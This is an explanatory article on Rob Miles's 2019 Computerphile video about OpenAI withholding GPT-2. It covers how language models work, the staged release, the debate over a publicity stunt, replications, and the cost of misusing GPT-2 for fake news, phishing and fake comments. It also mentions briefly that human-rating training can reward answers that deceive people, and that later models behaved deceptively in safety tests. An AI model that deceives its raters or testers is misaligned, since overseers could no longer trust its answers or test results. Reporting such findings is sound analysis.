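# Rob Miles on Computerphile: "GPT-2: Why Didn't They Release It?"

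## What was GPT-2, and what did OpenAI hold back?

"GPT-2: Why Didn't They Release It?" is a nine-minute video that the YouTube channel Computerphile published on 24 July 2019. In it, Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, discusses a decision that AI researchers had been arguing about since February. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that was then a non-profit, had built GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually convincing text. It declined to publish the full version because it feared people would misuse it, and some researchers thought the refusal was a publicity stunt. According to the video's one-line description in TheTVDB's *GPT-2* (2020), Miles suggests why the refusal "might not just be" a publicity stunt.

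Sean Riley films and edits Computerphile, a YouTube channel of short films about computer science. The channel has ties to the computer science department at the University of Nottingham, and its sister project is Numberphile, Brady Haran's channel about mathematics. Miles also has his own YouTube channel. Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* introduced him as "Rob Miles of the University of Nottingham". He was still explaining language models on Computerphile in February 2023, in *ChatGPT with Rob Miles*.

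The video is the last of four in a series that summer, and TheTVDB lists their dates and lengths. Computerphile's *AI Language Models & Transformers* (2019) appeared on 26 June and covered the general technique. "Unicorn AI" introduced GPT-2 on 4 July through its most famous piece of writing, and "More GPT-2, the 'writer' of Unicorn AI" followed on 17 July. A viewer who watched in order had seen about 47 minutes on what GPT-2 was and how it worked before reaching the question of its release.

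### How a language model writes

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every possible next word, high for "Paris" and very low for "cheese". More precisely, it predicts tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, and it has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. During training, the model processes an enormous amount of text in batches. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size.

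The underlying principle fits on one line, and Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI's researchers described GPT-2, start from it. For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The term p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) means the probability of the third token given the first two. The probability of a whole article is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A program that can estimate those probabilities can also write an article.

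GPT-2 writes text one token at a time. A person supplies some opening lines, called the prompt. The program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. Only the text so far carries over from one round to the next. A few hundred rounds produce a news story.

For many of the samples in the paper, the researchers had the program draw each token at random from the 40 most likely, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same prompt yields a different article each time. GPT-2 works from at most 1,024 tokens, and anything earlier has no influence on the next word. It uses a network design called the transformer, the subject of the first video in the series. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, lets each prediction draw directly on any earlier token within that limit.

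### Scale, not design

None of this was new in 2019. In the VoiceTube transcript of "Unicorn AI", Miles calls GPT-2 "pretty much just a transformer" and does not credit OpenAI with any amazing discovery. By his account, OpenAI had noticed that transformers kept improving with more data and more parameters, and that nobody had yet found where the improvement stopped, so it built a very big transformer.

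*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, similarly describes GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and colleagues list modest design changes. They doubled the context window from 512 to 1,024 tokens, enlarged the vocabulary, and changed where and how the network rescales its internal values.

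OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Indiscriminate scrapes of the web contain a lot of gibberish, and paying people to filter them would have been very expensive. The researchers instead followed links that users had posted on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only those with at least three "karma", Reddit's score of votes from other users. This was a crude sign that somebody had found the page interesting or funny. About 45 million links qualified. The researchers then removed duplicates, cleaned up the text and took out Wikipedia, which other researchers' test sets often draw on, leaving slightly over 8 million documents. Miles says he had heard that Google's entire index of the web was also 40 gigabytes in 1998.

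The best evidence that GPT-2 performed well because of its size is OpenAI's comparison of four versions of different sizes, trained on the same text and given the same tests. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only with at least 50 tokens of context. The smallest version got 46% right, and the next two got 55% and 60%. The full model got 63%, a record at the time, though people score above 95%. Even the full model had not learned all it could from its training text, so there was little reason to think the gains from size had levelled off.

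Miles also stresses that OpenAI tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. The usual procedure was to train a general model and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples for each task. Without that step, GPT-2 still beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, several of them against models trained on exactly the kind of text in the test. It could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, provided that the prompt made the task look like ordinary text. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after an article, because on the web a summary tends to follow those letters.

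The summaries were poor, and by the standard measure they barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. On a test of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, and Radford and colleagues judged its performance without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 in 2019 was thus a weak assistant, but it was good at writing plausible prose, and that ability worried OpenAI. It is also a tiny model by later standards. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20.

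### The unicorn story

A person wrote the first two sentences of OpenAI's best-known GPT-2 sample, in which a scientist discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and, more surprisingly, the unicorns speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the next nine paragraphs. In "Unicorn AI", Miles goes through the result almost word by word, working out what a good guess at each next word would have to depend on.

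The prompt is written like a newspaper science story, and the training text contained many of those. Such stories usually introduce the scientist around the third paragraph, and GPT-2's third paragraph opens with "Dr." A name has to come next. The Andes are in South America, so a Spanish or Portuguese name is likely, and the text continues with "Jorge Pérez". Since the story is about animals, Pérez is an evolutionary biologist. Reporters normally say at once where a scientist works, so "University of" follows, and universities are often named after cities. La Paz, in the Bolivian Andes, comes next, although the Andes were mentioned several sentences earlier. Miles begins to say that the program has remembered such things, then corrects himself and says it has paid attention to them across that distance. After introducing Pérez, the article refers to him mostly by surname, as newspapers do,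 and soon quotes him.

The sixth paragraph of GPT-2's article impressed Miles most. The prompt mentioned both the herd and its English, but the first five paragraphs covered only the herd. In the sixth, the scientists discover that the creatures "also spoke some fairly regular English", about where a journalist would have mentioned it. Language models were known to be bad at retaining a detail for that long, so he thinks the sample looks more impressive to someone who knows how the models work.

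From this example, he also infers that GPT-2 knows something about the world. It has only statistical relationships between words to go on, but people use words to talk about the world, so he thinks a program that predicts them well must implicitly encode some facts, such as which cities lie in the Andes and what people there are called. He bases this on the output alone, and nobody had examined the model's internals to see what produced "La Paz". Commentary on one finished story can also make every word look inevitable. The LAMBADA scores do support his narrower point about distance, since that test measures the same ability over many passages.

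The story also contains mistakes. The unicorns have four horns. They may descend from a lost race of people who lived in South America before humans arrived, but two paragraphs later the lost race is alien, and DNA would have to confirm the link. Miles says the text gets "a little bit unhinged" towards the end.

The sample was also chosen from a batch. Its caption in the paper reads "Cherry pick of 10 samples", so OpenAI generated about ten continuations and printed the one it liked. Radford and colleagues add that the model can handle prompts this unlike its training text, but that the quality is generally lower. OpenAI was fairly open about this in its announcement. It acknowledged that a good sample took a few tries, and that even on subjects the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, only about half of the attempts were reasonable. The failures included repetition,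 abrupt changes of subject and fires that burned under water. Having to select samples is less of a problem for a person who needs one convincing article and can discard nine others than for a program that posts unattended, with no one to discard the bad samples.

### What stayed behind, and for how long

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the dataset, and the training code. The weights matter most because anyone who has these trained parameters can run or fine-tune the model without asking OpenAI. An outsider who lacked them would have to train an equivalent model, which was harder without the dataset and training code.

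On the day it announced GPT-2, OpenAI published the smallest of the model's four versions, the code for generating text from it, and a paper describing the method. It withheld the larger versions, citing the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the means to reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

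In its February announcement, OpenAI set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In a May update, it introduced the phrase "staged release", which means publishing a model in steps, from smaller versions to larger ones, and watching for harm between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the sequence. The model sizes it lists differ slightly from those in the February paper, although the four models are the same, and both sets of figures are in use.

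| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in the February paper |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million |

When Miles's video appeared, then, only the two smallest versions were public, and the larger of those had less than a quarter of the full model's parameters. The 774-million version was still a month away. Since May OpenAI had been sharing the two bigger models privately with partners in AI and security research, but an ordinary viewer could not test the program that the argument was about. What a viewer could try was already striking. The writer at Boing Boing installed the 345-million version, gave it the first paragraph of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and was "blown away". (The same post calls it a "345MB-trained model", which confuses the number of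 parameters with the amount of training text. All four versions trained on the same 40 gigabytes.)

In August OpenAI released the third version and said it planned to publish the last one in a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the new release changed its mind. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final step, the release of the full model's weights, on 5 November, fifteen weeks after the video. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding the full GPT-2 no longer kept the most powerful text generator out of circulation. OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

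## What misuse was feared, and how does Miles explain it?

In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI named four malicious uses for a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. No transcript of Miles's video has been found, so his own list may differ. In the VoiceTube transcript of "Unicorn AI", though, he says GPT-2 can produce "really nice news articles" and almost any other kind of text that its training data contained enough of. His examples are harmless: *Lord of the Rings* fan fiction and a recipe for peppermint chocolate cake. But the web also contains many product reviews and angry comments, which suggests GPT-2 could imitate those too.

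People could already write all of this by hand, and OpenAI was worried about quantity. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that scale was the thing to discuss. He also pointed out that influence campaigns had done damage without any such tool. A language model makes writing cheaper, so it should matter most to people whose main expense is writing. This applies to some of the four uses more than others.

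### Misleading news articles

People who publish false news mostly want political influence or advertising money. In 2016 Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News traced at least 140 websites about American politics to Veles, a town in Macedonia, where young people, including teenagers, ran them for the advertising income. Most of the stories were copied from fringe American sites, so these publishers had hardly any writing costs to save. They needed readers, and they found them by posting links on Facebook.

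This counts against the news scenario, but a copied story has drawbacks. Somebody else must have written the lie first, and a fact-checker who has debunked the original can find the copies with a text search. With GPT-2, a publisher could type a false headline and an opening sentence and get a new article each time. The publisher could also surround one lie with dozens of dull, harmless stories to make an invented local newspaper look real.

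GPT-2 was hard to steer because it continued a text rather than following instructions. It also contradicted itself, as in the unicorn story. The contradictions may not have mattered much. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay supporting OpenAI's decision, argues that fake news never had to be consistent or convincing, as long as it echoed its headline. But if nobody reads the article closely, a person can write it carelessly too, and the model saves less work. Either way, the publisher still has to get people to see the story.

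### Spam and phishing

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, often by posing as a bank or an employer. In November 2019 OpenAI called spam and phishing "high-volume/low-yield operations", as quoted in Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019). A spammer sends a million emails and makes a profit if a handful of people respond. The cost of writing one email is practically nothing when spread over a million copies, so cheaper writing does not help a spammer who sends everybody the same message.

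A model helps more when the messages have to differ. Mail filters look for text that arrives in many inboxes at once, and a model can write a different version for each recipient and tailor it to that person. John Seymour and Philip Tully, of the security company ZeroFOX, tested this on Twitter in 2016 with an earlier text generator, which wrote harmless imitation phishing tweets based on what each target had posted. It reached more than 800 people and got 275 of them to click. A journalist doing the same job by hand in the same time reached 129 people and got 49 clicks. The journalist did slightly better per message (38% against roughly 34%), but the program got more clicks because it was about six times as fast.

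In some frauds, most of the work comes after the first email. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that these scammers benefit from an absurd opening email, because sceptical people delete it and only the most gullible reply. The scammer then spends hours on each of them. A program that could hold those conversations would let the scammer answer everybody. GPT-2 was poorly suited to this, because it lost the thread and got most factual questions wrong. Even with a good program, the scammer would still need mail servers that providers had not blocked and bank accounts to receive the money.

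### Impersonation

A criminal can write one fake email from a company director in a few minutes. A model becomes useful for imitating many people, or one person for months. Someone could fine-tune GPT-2 on a target's old posts so that it picks up the vocabulary and favourite subjects a human imitator would have to study.

Style is only a small part of a successful impersonation. Readers mostly trust a message because of the account it comes from, so the impostor still has to break into the real account or build a convincing copy. GPT-2 also had no information about what the real person had done yesterday, and would make something up. On its own, impersonation looks like the weakest of the four scenarios, but OpenAI was also considering text combined with synthetic images, audio and video. It said the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online, as deepfakes had already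 made necessary for pictures. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misuse.

### Fake users

Writing makes up much more of the cost of an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its staff have to make fake supporters post regularly, respond to the news, and sound different from each other. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg employed hundreds of people, some of whom posed as Americans online. In a February 2018 indictment, US prosecutors said the wider project's monthly budget was more than $1.25 million by September 2016. A model could write some of the posts, and it would also help people who lack fluent English.

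OpenAI noted that political groups were already using "robotic tools, fake accounts and dedicated teams" to harass people and drown them out. By fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, OpenAI's researchers could also generate new reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. A dishonest seller could use the same method to produce fake reviews.

Variety matters here because repetition can reveal that comments are fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million comments. Data scientist Jeff Kao used software to group them by similarity. In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments Were Likely Faked* (2017), he reported that 1.3 million seemed to come from one template, making the same points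 in the same order with synonyms swapped in phrase by phrase.

A template like this can defeat a search for exact duplicates. Ten slots with four possible phrases in each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different comments. Two of these comments will still share the same phrase in two or three slots on average, and their sentences will run in the same order, so software that looks for similar texts can group them. GPT-2 does not use a template, and one prompt can produce comments that differ in length, argument and order as well as wording.

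Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tried this in October 2019. He used GPT-2 to generate 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid public health insurance programme, submitted them to a federal website, and later withdrew them. He reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that people did no better than chance when they tried to tell the generated comments from real ones.

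Wording each comment differently would not have hidden everything about the net neutrality campaigns, because investigators had business records showing who paid whom. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student on the other side of the argument was responsible for 7.7 million.

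Social media adds obstacles that a comment form may not have. Platforms can demand a phone number for each account, or detect that a thousand accounts share one internet connection. New accounts also have no followers, so their posts may reach nobody. Users also notice odd behaviour. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, describes how Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, ran bots on the forum 4chan, where they made about 30,000 posts in a few days. Regular users took a few days to work out what was going on.

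On the day the video came out, a reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Why didn't OpenAI release the "Unicorn" version of its AI storytelling software?* (2019) discussed the idea that the delay would give social media companies time to prepare for fake users. The reader did not attribute this idea to Miles. The reader doubted that helping those companies was a public good, and said convincing bots would threaten their advertising business, which depends on counting real people.

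### What 10,000 comments would cost

An example with invented numbers shows the possible saving. Suppose a campaign wants 10,000 comments and pays people $10 an hour to write 20 comments an hour. The work takes 500 hours and costs $5,000. If a model drafts the comments and a person only checks them, at 600 an hour, the checking takes about 17 hours and costs about $167, plus computing, as long as every draft is good enough.

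With GPT-2, every draft would not be good enough. Even on familiar subjects only about half its samples were reasonable, and the unicorn story was the best of about ten. The checker would therefore have to read more than 10,000 drafts:

| Method | Drafts to read | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | none | 500 | $5,000 |
| Model, every draft usable | 10,000 | 17 | $167 |
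| Model, one in two usable | 20,000 | 33 | $333 |
| Model, one in ten usable | 100,000 | 167 | $1,667 |

If p is the share of drafts worth keeping, each usable comment costs 10 / (600 × p) dollars in wages, against 50 cents for one written by hand. The model is cheaper as long as p is above 1/30. A campaign could throw away 28 of every 29 drafts and still save a little money, before paying for computing. This works for short comments because a checker can judge one in six seconds, which is long enough to notice an error such as a fire burning under water. A full news article would take several minutes to check, so the saving would be smaller.

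The same calculation helps explain why OpenAI held back the larger versions in particular. A better model raises p, and once p is close to 1, the campaign may drop the checker. In May 2019, OpenAI said that the 345-million-parameter version produced coherent text less easily than the full model. It also listed the role of humans in the writing process among the factors it had considered before releasing that version.

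Wages are only part of the cost, though. If each comment also needs its own account, at an invented price of 50 cents, the accounts add $5,000 however the campaign writes its text. The total then falls by a little under half at best, from $10,000 to about $5,167, even though wages fall by 97%. A platform can undo much of the saving by making accounts harder to get.

### Miles's later videos

Miles discussed larger language models in later Computerphile appearances, but there is little on record of him discussing spam or propaganda there. Summify's *GPT3*, a machine-made summary of his 2020 video on GPT-3, mentions no such discussion, but it does include an experiment relevant to the news scenario. People tried to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, from articles written by humans. They were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would have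 given 50%. With a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, they were right 76% of the time.

By February 2023, Miles was discussing a different sort of danger. That month, Computerphile published his video on ChatGPT, with a description saying that it "may not be dangerous, yet". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers. The video explains that because people can only rate what they can judge, this training can end up rewarding answers that deceive them. According to lethalintelligence, in *Curb your AI safety*, Miles expressed his fear of an arms race in AI development in another Computerphile video the following month, days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

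## Was withholding the model a publicity stunt?

Many AI researchers did not believe that OpenAI withheld the model because it feared misuse. Within days of the announcement, they were joking that they too had made an amazing breakthrough but the results were too dangerous to share. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt, and OpenAI's decision was the first known case of a major laboratory citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

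The accusation combined three complaints, that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that secrecy hurt honest researchers while barely hindering attackers, and that the announcement served OpenAI's own image. Any of these can be true without the others, since a laboratory can sincerely overestimate a danger or benefit from a warning that turns out to be right.

### How dangerous was GPT-2?

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. But in an interview for Vincent's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), an article in The Verge, she agreed that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat, though she doubted that restricting one model would solve the problem. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving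 that GPT-2 was dangerous.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, disputed that GPT-2 was special. On his blog, Approximately Correct, he called the results "interesting but not surprising". He would have expected any of dozens of equally good laboratories to take the same step within a month or two. In 2015 he had trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model if the whole field was about to reach the same results.

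Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, replied to Vincent that the lab had consulted outside experts and that its warning was about increasingly capable text generators in general as well as GPT-2. He conceded that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". This was a large concession, because a warning about future systems is not in itself a reason to withhold the present one.

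Brundage's better argument was that publication is irreversible. OpenAI could release the weights later, but it could not recall them once thousands of people had downloaded them. In a panel discussion reported by VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, he and his colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones. On this view, not yet knowing whether GPT-2 was dangerous was reason enough to withhold it.

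But the same reasoning applies to almost any new model, so it needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and in February OpenAI had none. EFF, the digital rights group, objected to this. OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until somebody has fixed it. That practice always ends in publication, but OpenAI had given no date. The staged release it adopted in May partly met this objection.

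### Who could rebuild it anyway?

Anandkumar also argued that the secrecy hindered the wrong people. Most academics could not afford the computing power needed to rebuild GPT-2, but a government running a propaganda campaign could.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai estimated the price of training GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips for a month. Renting a server with eight chips cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Alternatively, someone could buy eight chips and a machine to house them for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

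Howard saw arguments for and against the delay. It gave everyone a couple of months to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to get used to surprising an unprepared public with new threats. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power, which could easily find $100,000, while small organisations could not. He also thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, which would work best if many people took part. Although he made this case for release, he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

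Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, was surer that OpenAI should release the model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about Photoshop at least partly protects people from doctored pictures, while knowing about a bomb protects no one from it. He therefore argued that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its power as widely known as possible. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay.

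Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered Zhang in an essay supporting OpenAI, also published in The Gradient. People mostly use photographs to back up what they say in words, he argued, so learning to distrust all writing would do far more harm than learning to distrust pictures. He then considered how the public might adapt. Verifying every account would end anonymity. Trusting only a circle of known people would produce echo chambers and make open forums pointless. Writing longer, more complicated posts would work only until the models improved. Zhang's comparison seems weakest here, because readers who learn to doubt every anonymous comment also doubt the honest ones.

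But Zelikman admitted that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain from such a model were also best able to build their own. He hoped the delay would give lawmakers time to act.

### Image and money

Lipton came closest to directly accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity. In his post he complained that it habitually used its blog to push immature work into the news, often by playing up the safety aspects. The New York Times had once covered OpenAI's finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns the wrong behaviour, which did not surprise specialists. The big GPT-2 stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's blog post, and he thought it likely that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage. But he also found it plausible that the fake articles had genuinely alarmed its staff.

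OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* described an email to reporters that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". One headline described an AI so powerful that it must be "kept locked up for the good of humanity". Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had warned journalists about the model's failures and hoped they would notice more for themselves. He said some did, though perhaps fewer than OpenAI had imagined.

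OpenAI wanted attention partly because it was trying to start an argument about what AI researchers should publish. Zelikman openly approved. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he wrote that a flat refusal to release the model carried more emotional force than a promise to wait for better laws. Lipton thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. When a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had said it was only buying time, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly.

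The suspicion that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to attract investors rests on timing. In March 2019, a month after announcing the model, OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. On 22 July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and Computerphile published Miles's video two days later. Fame must have helped OpenAI raise money, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft invested because OpenAI withheld the model rather than because the model was good. GPT-2 would have impressed an investor even if OpenAI had published it on the first day.

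There is also evidence that the policy predated GPT-2. *Better language models*, OpenAI's February announcement, quoted its charter from the previous year, in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Brundage was the lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which urged researchers to let the risk of misuse influence their work. Howard thought critics should engage with that record before calling the decision hype. The record makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the policy as a pretext for GPT-2, though a company can also benefit from a policy it sincerely holds.

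According to TheTVDB's description of the video, Miles's position is that the decision "might not just be" a PR stunt, which leaves room for publicity as one motive among others. The description doesn't give his reasons. The VoiceTube transcript of "Unicorn AI" shows that he had already accepted Lipton's premise in the technical dispute, while still admiring the results. Howard made a similar point about the academics who saw nothing new. He said laypeople were reacting to what the program could do, and every layperson he had spoken to was stunned.

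### How much time did it buy?

Two replicas from the summer of 2019 show how well OpenAI managed to limit who had the technology at first.

Connor Leahy, a student, announced in June that he had built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent around 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google had lent him the hardware for free through a research programme. He also asked people to talk him out of publishing. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but he kept the model private after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous AI. Shlegeris helped persuade him that GPT-2 itself was not the issue, because somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns.

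It was also a poor copy. Researchers measure a language model's error by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = p(s₁, …, sₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests long-range prediction, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. He thought his model wrote worse than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He had as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess at details of the training, and those guesses affected the results. That suggests the unpublished training code was a real obstacle to replicating GPT-2.

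The obstacle lasted until August, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. It scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. Google again provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000, matching Howard's estimate. IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator once said it was too dangerous to release* reported that OpenAI knew of at least five replications by then.

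Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a model of this quality from the general public for about six months, longer than Howard's "couple of months". But anyone could download a near equivalent for about the last eleven weeks before OpenAI's release. Nobody can say how long withholding it delayed a government, because a government would have had no reason to announce its copy.

Cohen thought the delay did more harm than good. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them slowed defenders more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had partly addressed this by sharing the bigger models with selected research partners, but the two students were not among them. They had repeatedly tried and failed to reach GPT-2's developers with technical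 questions.

Since then the price has collapsed. Most of the figures come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now publishes simplified training code, and Willison has collected several of them:

| Date | Model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 (Karpathy's estimate) | about $43,000 |
| 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's full-size replica | about $50,000 |
| May 2024 | Karpathy's copy of the smallest version, 124 million parameters | $20 |
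| July 2024 | Karpathy's copy of the full version | $672 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat, which beats the full version's combined score on 22 tests | about $73 |

The often quoted $20 is the price of training the smallest GPT-2. Karpathy calculates that the cost of matching the full model's performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a $43,000 cost barrier falls to $1,000 in roughly four years, even if nobody leaks the weights.

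### A rehearsal for later models

A six-month delay was a small benefit for so much argument, but OpenAI's defenders usually justified it as a precedent for handling riskier research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate" them. Zelikman similarly called GPT-2 a good toy example and wanted researchers to debate the issue before the stakes rose.

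Outside reactions were mixed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had done little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare".

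Some developers immediately followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, held back a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and that Grover's developers at first kept its largest versions private. An analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the discussion of publication norms attracted more attention than any other in AI governance in 2019, and credited GPT-2 with starting it.

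When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights instead of releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2, and let customers use the model through its own servers. This allowed OpenAI to watch for misuse and cut people off, which staged release could not, and to charge for access. Keeping the weights now served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes its motive even harder to judge from outside. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for not even disclosing the model's size.

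Other companies shared their models. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size. Tech Policy Press' *In the name of openness* noted the irony that Facebook was being more open than OpenAI, which was founded on a promise to share its work. Researchers had to apply for the largest version, but from 2023 Meta and others published strong open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker might do with it. Rao had asked for that kind of test in 2019. By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were publishing the strongest open-weight models, which were some months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model still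 gives a company little more than a head start.

Even so, the idea of withholding models has survived among leading AI developers. Dario Amodei, one of the GPT-2 paper's six authors, now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it had matching safeguards. That is close to OpenAI's reasoning in 2019, but it adds a condition for release. Some later models have also behaved deceptively in safety tests, a problem GPT-2 never posed, and keeping their weights private does not solve it.

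In 2024 Clark, who had also moved to Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision. In the passages that Willison quotes, he does not describe it as a stunt. He thinks that well-informed forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that he and others have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. This becomes "a big problem", he writes, when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He concedes much of what Rao and Lipton had said about exaggeration, and had become wary of giving governments powers over AI that they would be reluctant to hand back. He still supported OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor the spread of AI and its effects on society more systematically.

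## Did the misuse happen?

In November 2019, after nine months of watching how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. Spammers, propagandists and publishers of fake news now all use language models far better than GPT-2. The harm this does is harder to judge, because a machine-written scam email is harmless if nobody reads it, and a million people can read a propaganda article without changing their minds. Researchers have mostly studied separately whether people use generated text, whether it reaches anyone, and whether it changes what readers believe or do.

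### Tests on GPT-2

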